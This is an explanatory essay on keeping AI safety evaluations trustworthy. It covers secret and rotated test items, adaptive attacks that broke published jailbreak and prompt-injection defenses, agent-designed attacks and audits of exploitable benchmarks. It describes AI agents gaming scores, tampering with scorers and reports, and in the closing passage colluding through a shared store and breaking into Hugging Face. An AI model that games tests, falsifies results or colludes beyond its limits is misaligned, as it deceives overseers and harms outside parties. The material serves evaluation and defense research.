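Keeping a test item secret achieves little if the item is enumerable, meaning that it comes from a list short enough for an optimizer to prepare for every entry. In Gallego's searches for faster programs, the models guessed that the hidden problem sizes would be powers of two and wrote special cases for them. Two hidden sizes exposed this only because they were not powers of two.

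AILuminate keeps its official prompts secret, but its 12 hazard categories and two types of user are public. One type of user asks for harmful material outright, and the other adds a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. The categories and user types make 24 combinations, each with about 500 official prompts. A developer can write thousands of practice prompts for every combination without seeing any of the official ones. MLCommons prohibits the crudest shortcut, which is to analyze the topics in each category and tune the system to refuse them selectively.

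For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, the published standard accepts an answer with a suitable disclaimer anywhere in it, whether or not the advice is correct. Even without knowing the 1,000 hidden prompts in this category, a developer could probably pass nearly all of them with a model that attached a disclaimer to every such answer.

Famous test scenarios, such as Anthropic's blackmail dilemma, are guessable in the same way, even if an evaluator changes the names and the company.

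Preparing a model for every case a test can include is not always gaming. If a model is safe in all 24 AILuminate combinations, its score is valid for those combinations. A score misleads when readers apply it beyond the cases the test covers, for example when they treat results from five temptation scenarios as evidence about every situation that might tempt an agent.

Evaluators can create more test attacks by combining parts of known ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes how researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, recombined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts to produce a ranking. But a large number of combinations can still be easy to prepare for. Twenty blocks taken four at a time give 4,845 attacks, yet a developer could prepare for them by training a filter to spot just the 20 blocks. Whether that counts as overfitting or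 good defense depends on whether real attackers use other blocks.

### Comparing scores from different rotations

Suppose a model passes 90% of the spring items and its successor passes 85% of the autumn items. The successor may be less safe, or the autumn items may be harder.

Makers of school and licensing exams handle this with item response theory, which MLCommons is adopting for AILuminate. In a common version, the chance that a system passes an item is

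P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where *θ* is the system's level (here, of safety), *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates stronger systems from weaker ones. If *a* is 1, a system two units above an item's difficulty passes 88% of the time. On an item half a unit harder, the same system passes 82% of the time.

Evaluators estimate such a shift by reusing some old items, called anchor items, in the new set. If both models pass 88% of the anchors, they are probably about equally safe, and the drop from 90% to 85% comes mainly from harder new items.

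Anchors stay in use longest, so they are the most likely to leak. A model that has trained on them will do better on them than on the new items. The evaluator will then conclude that the new items are hard and adjust the model's score upward, so the leak makes the model appear safer. Leaks are easier to notice if evaluators replace the anchors gradually and compare results on older and newer ones.

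Unlike exam boards, AI evaluators can give a new test to an old, unchanged test-taker. AILuminate's grades use a related idea. For all but the top grade, MLCommons divides a system's rate of unsafe answers by a reference rate taken from the two best-scoring small open models. If new prompts raise both rates in the same proportion, the grade stays the same. The top grade instead requires at most 0.1% unsafe answers, so a system could lose that grade on a harder set even if its safety hasn't changed. The reference also improves as better open models appear, so a "Good" from one year is not equivalent to a "Good" from another. MLCommons requires companies to label results from retired versions as obsolete.

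Computerized exams also use exposure control, which limits how often each question appears. In an adaptive exam, software chooses each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. Without a limit, it tends to pick the most informative questions so often that many candidates come to know them. One way to limit exposure is to choose at random among several suitable questions.

For AI tests, the cap should apply per company, not per model. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that human candidates remember little of an exam, while an evaluator who tests a model through the company's online interface sends the company the full text of every item. With 12,000 prompts, an evaluator could show each company a different 1,000 in each of twelve tests. The scores would be less precise, and the evaluator would need anchors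 or a reference model to compare them.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders cannot find faulty items in a private set, reproduce its scores or see whether its makers have favored a client. Truong and colleagues warn about organizations that build a benchmark, run it, and sell access or advice to the companies they test. They recommend keeping the items, answer keys and scoring rules private while publishing what the test should measure and the evidence that it does. The College Board keeps the questions on the SAT, an American college admission test, private but publishes studies of how well scores predict college grades. A safety evaluator could similarly publish evidence on whether scores predict incidents after release.

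Hiding how the evaluator will combine results can also discourage gaming. Truong and colleagues describe an economic model from 2018 in which the evaluator announces that it will choose at random between two weightings of its measures. The developer then has to work on all the measures, not only those it can raise most easily. This randomization can work better than the best fully transparent scheme if the developer dislikes risk and knows better than the evaluator which measures are easiest to raise.

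Private tests can also treat companies unequally. Chatbot Arena, for example, let a few companies test many versions privately. ARC Prize chooses which models to verify and requires commercial interfaces to have more than $10 million in monthly revenue. It expects large companies to be under enough commercial pressure to build models that work beyond the benchmark. Its sponsors get no privileged access to the hidden tasks. Smaller developers can post results on a community leaderboard, but ARC Prize does not normally verify them. This is unequal, but each additional company that runs the hidden tasks could leak them.

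### Hiding the items from the model's owner

An outside evaluator usually has to send the test items to the company or obtain the model's weights, which companies rarely share. A contract can forbid the company to keep the items, but the evaluator has to trust it to comply. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a technical alternative. Two outside groups tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. AVERI, an institute that audits AI systems, used reserve AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own unreleased prompts.

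Both tests ran in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. As Trask and colleagues describe the general procedure:

1. One party starts the enclave, and both check a signed fingerprint of the software running on it.
2. The company uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the prompts, each with the code needed to run them.
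3. Each party reviews the other's code, with trade secrets blacked out, and approves it.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever parties they have agreed on.

The pilot fell short of this in some respects. Google could not rebuild the model's software entirely from open-source parts, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of it. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. The general method is secure as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude against a user. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, so the evaluators had to trust it more than they would have had to trust a neutral host.

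According to Trask and colleagues, the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. The computing overhead is below 5%. An enclave hides only the test items, so any scores Google receives still count toward the feedback total.

### The supply of good items

All of this uses up test questions, and *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) reports that expert-written ones can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each. The paper uses language models to write new questions instead. An evaluator model reads some of the target model's right and wrong answers, identifies a possible weakness and writes a question to test for it. A second model checks that the question is valid and difficult, and a program rejects questions too similar to existing ones.

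The checking model rejected 40 to 70% of the proposals, depending on the subject, and the similarity test removed another 20 to 50%. More than half were therefore unusable in every subject. Twenty people then reviewed 20 of the surviving questions about common misconceptions. On every question, the majority agreed with the checking model, although the reviewers agreed with one another only 71% of the time on average.

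Like red-team attacks, these questions do not yield a population score, and models tested on different questions are hard to compare. Many of the questions also worked on other models, so an evaluator could pool questions aimed at several models and give every model the same test.

MLCommons wants to increase its supply of prompts by accepting them from volunteers and vetted members of the public as well as from contractors. A wider group should write more varied prompts, but more people will then know some of the hidden ones.

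### Rules of current programs

ARC Prize divides its tasks into public, semi-private and private sets. It tests leading commercial models on the semi-private set, which has 120 tasks in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark. Companies must agree to retain no data, and ARC Prize tells them not to use its evaluations as a development tool. It does not enable web search, which could leak the tasks. It still expects that some tasks may leak over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It uses the private set for competitions, and a small group of trusted parties has access to that set.

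The foundation also accepts a new score from an outside submission only if the public and semi-private scores agree within 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The limits differ because the public and semi-private sets are more closely matched in difficulty in some versions than in others. In 2024, ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reported that an older competition winner scored 39% on public tasks and 17% on semi-private ones, while a newer system scored 42% and 43%.

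The 3-point limit is strict for such a small set. If the 120 tasks were a random sample and a system could solve half of all such tasks, chance alone would move its semi-private score by more than 3 points about half the time. Matching the two sets for difficulty reduces this noise, but some systems with legitimate scores will probably still fail the check. A narrowing gap is also hard to interpret. The foundation treats it as a possible sign that the semi-private set has leaked, but the gap will also shrink as models come to solve nearly everything in both sets.

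Some benchmarks rely on recent questions instead of secret ones. LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems along with their release dates, so evaluators can select problems newer than a model's training data. LiveBench draws on recent material in several subjects and replaces questions over time. Truong and colleagues give an early example of why dates matter, in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

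A test problem with a known release date is fresh only for some models. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gives results as of March 2026 on LiveCodeBench problems from January to May 2025. The newest problems were about ten months old by then, so a reader has to know when the training data ended to judge whether the model could have seen them. Release dates also don't stop an agent from looking up answers if it can search the web during the test.

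AILuminate has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 private ones per language. For the first version, MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool, so comparing a system's scores on the two sets can reveal overfitting. If a system gives unsafe answers to 2% of such prompts and the prompts are independent, its two scores will rarely differ by chance by more than about 0.35 percentage points. A larger gap would suggest that the developer has fitted the system to the practice set. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts to rotate into the official set. A company that breaks the integrity rules, even by accident, can be permanently banned.

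MLCommons reports that AILuminate scores 75 out of 100 for longevity on BenchRisk, an independent framework, while the median for the 26 benchmarks BenchRisk covers is 5. MLCommons still expects AILuminate's prompts to lose value over time.

The scorer may be harder to protect than the prompts. MLCommons keeps the details of its scoring models confidential because a developer who had them could use them to filter a system's answers and get a perfect score without a perfectly safe system. But its online practice test uses the same scorer as the official test, so developers who run the practice test often enough could learn which unsafe answers the scorer tends to miss. They would keep that advantage even if MLCommons replaced the official prompts, because the same scorer would grade the new answers.

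## The adaptive-attack standard in adversarial machine learning

Secret test items do nothing to stop an outside attacker who works on the deployed system. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned systems, have built and tested defenses against such attackers for more than a decade. Many published defenses failed soon after they appeared. They had usually passed tests that used attacks not designed for them. Researchers therefore came to demand adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for a specific defense and revises based on how it responds.

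### Broken defenses for image classifiers

The field's standard problem is the adversarial example, an image changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. A common rule lets the attacker change each pixel by about 3% of the full brightness range. An attacker with access to the classifier's internals can compute the gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to make an error more likely. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in those directions, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats this, often hundreds of times.

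*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten methods of detecting images altered to fool a classifier. One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the attack at both the classifier and the detector, it succeeded every time, and the changes to the images were only about 10% larger. Against tailored attacks, five of the ten methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

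A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from one leading conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless to attackers, for example by adding randomness or a processing step that has no gradient. This stopped the usual attacks, but the adversarial examples still existed. By averaging over the randomness and using smooth approximations of the steps without gradients, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially.

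One of these defenses converted each pixel's brightness into a row of on-off values. Its creators combined it with adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated during training, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack cut this to 30%. A model with adversarial training alone kept about 50% accuracy, so the extra defense made the model easier to fool. The attack used to generate the defended model's training examples was too weak for it to learn to resist stronger ones.

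Adaptive attacks then became routine. Almost no defense papers included them in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen recent defenses they examined. They had chosen the defenses to cover different ideas and dropped none because of its results. In many of the original evaluations, researchers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense, without working out how to adapt it to the new one.

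Other evaluations contained mistakes. In one, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard objective and 32% with another, although the two normally differ by a few points at most. Tramèr and colleagues found that the attack code left out a standard step. Their own simpler attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero without setting off the detector. Another defense kept some of its accuracy under attack. Its two versions fell from 30% to 11% and from 55% to 37%, and longer searches lowered accuracy by only about one more point.

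Designing a new attack for every defense is slow, so researchers also built standard tools. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used it to rank more than 120 models on a public leaderboard. AutoAttack catches many careless evaluations, but Tramèr and colleagues point out two defenses that it broke only partly and their hand-designed attacks broke completely. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) adds that AutoAttack's changes to images are easy to detect, and that other attacks do better once the defender adds a simple detector. Croce and colleagues also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks,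 to keep developers from fitting their defenses to AutoAttack.

A few approaches have survived. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary images and does not protect against other kinds of changes. Certified defenses come with a mathematical proof, but it typically covers only the smallest of the changes that people can't notice.

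### Five rules for testing a defense

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned this experience into guidelines. Together with the papers on broken defenses, they amount to five rules:

1. **State the threat model.** A defender has to say what the attacker wants, knows and can do, because otherwise no experiment could contradict the claim. An attack counts as a refutation only if it stays within these limits. If a defense claims to withstand pixel changes of up to 3%, an attack that changes pixels by 10% may show that the defense is of little use, but the claim still stands.
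2. **Assume that the attacker knows the defense.** This is Kerckhoffs's principle, which the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. The security of a system should not depend on keeping its design secret.
3. **Design the attack for the defense.** Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found the same need in simulated control tasks. The attacker settings that worked best against one trained agent were often ineffective against another. They therefore tested each agent against 2,328 trained attackers, while earlier work typically used 30 to 200.
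4. **Check that the attack works.** It should succeed against an undefended model. It should succeed more often when the attacker may make larger changes, and always when there is no limit. An attacker with full access should do better than one without. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably faulty, and its failure against the defense means little.
5. **Report the strongest result for each case.** Suppose that two attacks each fool a classifier on half of the images, but on different halves. An attacker who can try both will always succeed, so the classifier's accuracy under attack is 0%, even though neither attack alone brings it below 50%.

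Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their detailed checklist as a certificate, since a completely ineffective defense could satisfy every item on it.

### Twelve defenses for language models

When researchers began to defend language models against jailbreaks and agent hijacking, many went back to testing with fixed lists of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs on small budgets. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 of these defenses adaptively. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations. They used four families of attack, all of which repeatedly propose an input, score the result and use the score to choose the next proposal:

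- Gradient methods use the model's internals to choose which words to change. Nasr and colleagues found them unreliable for text and used them against only one defense.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacker model makes five attempts per session and sees the target's reply and a score after each one. The researchers ran 32 sessions per case and used the scores to update the attacker's weights.
- In the search method, a language model rewrites promising earlier attempts, and a second model rates the results from 1 to 10. Each search could query the target up to 800 times.
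- Human attackers competed in a public contest.

For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack methods they expected to work best. The table gives the highest success rates they report for the automated attacks in their main results.

| Kind of defense | Results of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching about 95% or more, RPO 98% |
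| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor about 90% or more, PIGuard 71% |
| A check that relies on a secret | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel over 80% |

The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defenses were near zero. For MetaSecAlign, a language model trained to ignore instructions planted in its data, the reported rate was 2% on the fixed attacks in the agent benchmark AgentDojo. The search method reached 96% in the same setting.

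Keeping the design of the MELON defense secret would have stopped some attacks, but most would still have succeeded. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a neutral summarizing task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON flags the action as coming from planted instructions rather than from the user. Without any information about this mechanism, the search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker MELON's paper and code, it soon wrote instructions that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

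Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection, and flags the text if the model fails. The attacker never needed to learn the key. It found wording that let the model pass the check and still do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model would. (This figure measures how well the model did the attacker's task, so it is not strictly comparable with the other success rates.)

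The results on 80 AgentDojo cases also show that the fixed attack could reveal little. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
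| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with any of the defenses or with none. Anyone who used it to test a new defense on this model would have measured perfect protection, even if the defense did nothing. Testing the attack on the undefended model, as the fourth rule requires, would have exposed the problem.

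Nasr and colleagues conclude that most of the defenses offer little or no protection. Their evidence refutes the near-zero success rates, but some defenses did help against this attacker. Spotlighting cut the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% without reducing the number of ordinary tasks completed. PIGuard cut the rate on Gemini from 100% to 71%, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. The researchers expect that with a larger budget, the search would also reach a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini.

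### People against automated search

The contest had 40 challenges, $20,000 in prizes, and more than 500 participants. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they did not know whether a defense was active. At least one participant beat every challenge. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting alone.

The share of submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of the defenses here. The contest rewarded the shortest successful attack, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting variations, and different people attempted different challenges. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it, but for these reasons the difference is weak evidence that the filter helped attackers.

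Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search method on the 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries, while the humans collectively succeeded on all of them. The comparison favors the humans, because many people attempted each scenario but the search ran only once. Four independent searches per scenario would have had a combined success rate between 69% and 99%, depending on how much the scenarios differed in difficulty. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. The results therefore show that a large group of people can find attacks that one automated search misses, but not that a typical human attacker is better than the search.

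### Attacks designed by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". AI agents have since started to do this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether agents can break published image defenses on their own. The best agents succeeded 21% of the time on the real defenses and 75% of the time on versions written as security exercises, according to *Claudini* (2026).

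In *Claudini*, the agents write programs that search for attacks. An agent receives more than 30 earlier attack methods and their results, writes a new method, tests it on a fixed compute budget and tries again. The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, developed its methods on a single harmful request. On 40 held-out requests about chemical, biological and other weapons, the best method from each of two independent runs succeeded 75% and 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best earlier method.

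The second target was a 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, which the agents never worked on. They developed their methods on three unrelated models, with the artificial goal of making each model produce random sequences of tokens. Their best methods then succeeded against MetaSecAlign in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82% even after automatic tuning. This was not strictly an adaptive attack, because the agents' methods were general and nobody had designed them for this defense.

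The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas. Opus did much worse when it started with only one earlier method instead of the full collection, even though it had internet access. In one run it started to game the score, for example by exceeding the permitted length of the attack text, but this did not help on the held-out cases. These attacks need access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot run them directly on a model whose weights are private.

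Other systems need less access. *AutoRISE* (2026) has a coding agent repeatedly rewrite a program that generates jailbreaks, and keeps each change only if the score improves. The agent also learns which techniques worked on which targets and why the judges gave each score, which is much richer feedback than a single number. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), a researcher agent looks for general weaknesses in other agents and then writes attacks based on them. With one attack per held-out case, these attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best earlier search method. The researcher agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while the earlier methods used Qwen-3.7-Max to write their attacks, so this comparison alone does not show how much of the gain came from the method and how much from the model.

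*Claudini* proposes that every new defense should at least withstand agents of this kind. This is a sensible minimum because the test requires less expert labor than a hand-designed attack and is much harder to pass than a fixed list of attacks.

### What a failed attack is worth

One successful attack can refute a claim of robustness, but a failed one supports the claim only to the extent that the same attack would have succeeded against a weak defense. Suppose that an attack breaks a share *s* of weak defenses and never breaks a strong one. If a defense survives it, the odds that the defense is strong are multiplied by

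1 / (1 − s)

Surviving an attack that breaks 5% of weak defenses multiplies the odds that a defense is strong by only 1.05, while surviving one that breaks 95% multiplies them by 20. If one defense in ten is strong to begin with, surviving the weaker attack raises the probability that a defense is strong from 10% to about 10.5%, and surviving the stronger attack raises it to 69%.

Testers can estimate *s* by running the attack on defenses that others have already broken, or on models they have deliberately weakened. Carlini and colleagues recommend both as checks on new attacks. But the estimate will probably be too high, because a new defense can have a weakness the old ones lacked, and the attack may not be suited to it.

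The starting probability that a defense is sound also matters, and the record suggests it should be low. Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 defenses they attacked, each of which had survived its creators' own tests. If the 13 were a random sample, this result would still be compatible with about a fifth of such defenses being sound. Two of the nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined held up to their stated claims, and both used forms of adversarial training. Readers should therefore remain doubtful of a new defense that has survived its creators' adaptive attack, but they need not assume it is worthless.

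### Objections to the rules

Adaptive-attack evaluations deliberately leave out many of the limits on time, money and knowledge that real attackers face. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources because they want to know whether a defense can be broken at all, not how hard it is. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent may still reasonably care about the cost of an attack. On AgentDojo, the search needed a median of 14 queries for a successful attack on Llama 3.3 70B and 37 on MetaSecAlign, a hardened version of the same model. At ten cents a query, hardening would raise the price of a typical success from $1.40 to $3.70, an increase that would deter almost no attackers.

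The extra queries could matter if the service suspended accounts after 20 suspicious requests. The suspension rule would then be part of the defense, and the tester should attack it too, for example by spreading the attempts over several accounts. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) accounts for the attacker's limits within the rules by measuring how nine image defenses perform against adaptive attackers of different strengths who lack full access. This is more informative than a test against one deliberately weak attacker. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, as long as nobody mistakes this for robustness.

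The rules are also harder to follow for language models than for image classifiers. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that an image attacker has a clear goal, a limit on the permitted changes and a gradient to follow toward success. A jailbreak can be any text, nobody has a formula for "harmful", and small changes in wording have unpredictable effects. An attack strong enough to fool the target may also lead the judging model to label a harmful answer as harmless, in which case the tester would record a successful attack as a failure.

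For these reasons, surviving an automated attack is weaker evidence for a language model than for an image classifier. This is a reason to use several kinds of attack, including human ones, rather than return to fixed lists, which are weaker still. Rando and colleagues also report opposing views from some researchers, who think that preventing one kind of behavior may be simpler than classifying every possible image correctly, or that layers of imperfect protection may be enough in practice. Either could be true, but a developer who relies on layers still has to test them together against an attacker trying to get through all of them. The filters in Nasr and colleagues' tests failed even when combined.

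Developers can also tune defenses to a published attack. Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. The same applies to an AI agent with a fixed budget if developers can run it as often as they like and keep whichever defense survives. Such an agent is still harder to tune against than AutoAttack, because it can change its method after seeing the defense. For the same reason, its success does not contradict Tramèr and colleagues' main point that no fixed tool can replace tailoring the attack to the particular defense.

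Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a final test on held-out data. Developers can use public attacks freely during development, but someone should design a new attack once the defense is finished. If the developers then change the defense to stop that attack, they need another new attack to test it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and secret tests

Evaluators keep their test items secret, which is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay safe even when attackers know how it works. The secrecy protects the measurement rather than the system. If the items leak, the score becomes less reliable, but the system is as safe as before.

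Both practices also favor the tester, who can respond to a finished system while the developer cannot respond to the test. An attacker who knows the defense can design an attack for it, and a developer who doesn't know the test items cannot fit the system to them. An evaluation should therefore give its attackers the full design of the defense but hide the attacks from the developer until the test is over.

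Kerckhoffs's principle allows some secrets. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret. Carlini and colleagues consider a secret acceptable only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker who can query the system cannot extract any information about it.

Test items can meet the first condition if the evaluator can easily draw new ones from the same population. They cannot fully meet the second, because they leak through results and test runs, so they are like a key that becomes less secret with use. The population, the rules for drawing items and the scoring criteria correspond to the algorithm. An evaluator can publish all three, and a sound test should still work when developers know them.

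AILuminate's hidden scoring models, which developers can probe through the practice test, do worse on both conditions. The benchmark's makers could replace these models whenever they rotate the prompts. If they don't, they should assume developers know the models' weaknesses, and they should have people check a sample of the answers labeled safe.

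## Agents that attack the scoring instead of doing the task

While an outside attacker tries to get past a model's defenses, an agent taking a test can attack the test itself, because the agent often works on the same computer as the scorer or gives the scorer files to run.

### Three routes to an undeserved score

A system can score well without having the property a test measures in three ways:

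1. It can overfit the test items, like Gallego's programs that were fast only on the measured configurations.
2. It can meet the letter of the scoring rule, for example by adding a disclaimer to bad medical advice when the rule accepts any answer with a disclaimer.
3. It can interfere with the scorer or its records, for example by changing a failed result to a pass before anyone reads it.

Researchers usually call the second and third routes reward hacking.

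Fresh test items expose overfitting but do nothing against interference, which works whatever the task is. Suppose an agent honestly solves a share *a* of the tasks and falsifies the result on a share *h* of the rest. Its score is

a + (1 − a)·h

If *h* is 90%, an agent that solves 30% of the tasks scores 93%, and one that solves 60% scores 96%. New items of the same difficulty leave *a* and *h* unchanged, so each agent gets the same score again. The bounds on repeated feedback don't help either, because they limit the gap between the measured score and the population score, and interference raises both.

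New test items usually don't stop the second route either, but the evaluator can close it by writing a better rule. Preventing interference requires changes to the testing software. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems on which they could easily cheat, for instance by editing the test files. A language model that judged the agents' work was good at detecting clear cases of cheating, and adding held-out tests improved detection very little.

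Interfering with a test of whether an agent behaves well would make the agent look safer than it is, whereas cheating on a test of dangerous abilities makes it look more dangerous. Cheating of the second kind can also leave the evaluator with no usable estimate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* gives two figures for that model's time horizon (how long a task it can complete), one of 11 hours and one far above 16.

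### An audit of ten benchmarks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, examined how easily agents could cheat on ten popular benchmarks with about 8,600 tasks in total. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent through three stages:

1. The agent maps how the benchmark runs and scores a system, and notes every point where the scorer handles something the system can influence.
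2. It searches the code for eight classes of flaw that Wang and colleagues had compiled from earlier incidents.
3. It builds an exploit and improves it until the score is as high as possible without any task being done.

The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only the information and actions available to a model during a real test.

BenchJack found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, it stayed below 90% because the tasks are varied. Each class of flaw breaks a boundary between what the evaluator controls and what the agent can influence. The last column counts the benchmarks whose main exploit relied on that class of flaw, and some exploits relied on two.

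| Class of flaw | Boundary that fails | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent's changes affect the scorer | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solutions | 2 |
| Running the agent's code | The scorer executes material that the agent wrote | 2 |
| Instructions to the judge | A language model that grades the work treats the agent's text as instructions | 0 |
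| Weak text matching | The scorer accepts the right keywords in place of a right answer | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scorer checks something easier than the task | 1 |
| Trusting untrusted output | The scorer relies on reports, such as test results, that the agent can alter | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it does not need, such as the open internet | 0 |

Weak matching and gaps in the scoring logic belong to the second route, because the scorer works as written but its rule is flawed. Leaked answers are closer to overfitting, but replacing the test items doesn't help if the new answers are stored in the same place.

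The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to how exposed it is. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Isolation failures were less common than several other classes of flaw, but they tended to affect every task.

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it attacked the repaired versions. The share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, two widely used tests of coding and command-line work, remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues blame design flaws that a patch cannot fix, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process.

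Over three rounds of attack and repair, the share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10% on the four benchmarks where repair had worked best. It fell to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, which test agents on websites and desktop computers. Zero means only that BenchJack found no more exploits, and a different attacker might still find some.

The audit shows what a determined search can achieve with the benchmark's source code. It does not measure how often models cheat in ordinary runs, though some do. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model that scored 81.4% on SWE-bench but copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' version histories. All ten benchmarks measure ability rather than safety, but a safety evaluation built on the same kind of software would have the same weaknesses.

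### The ExploitGym incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to try to defeat a scorer, and broke into Hugging Face in the process. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. METR is an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

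The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each task names a software vulnerability that the agent has to use to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The benchmark's developers did not intend it, but an estimated 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the named vulnerability.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, many of them for days, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for other ways to pass. The agents all obtained software from the same internal store, and on July 8 some discovered they could leave messages there. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

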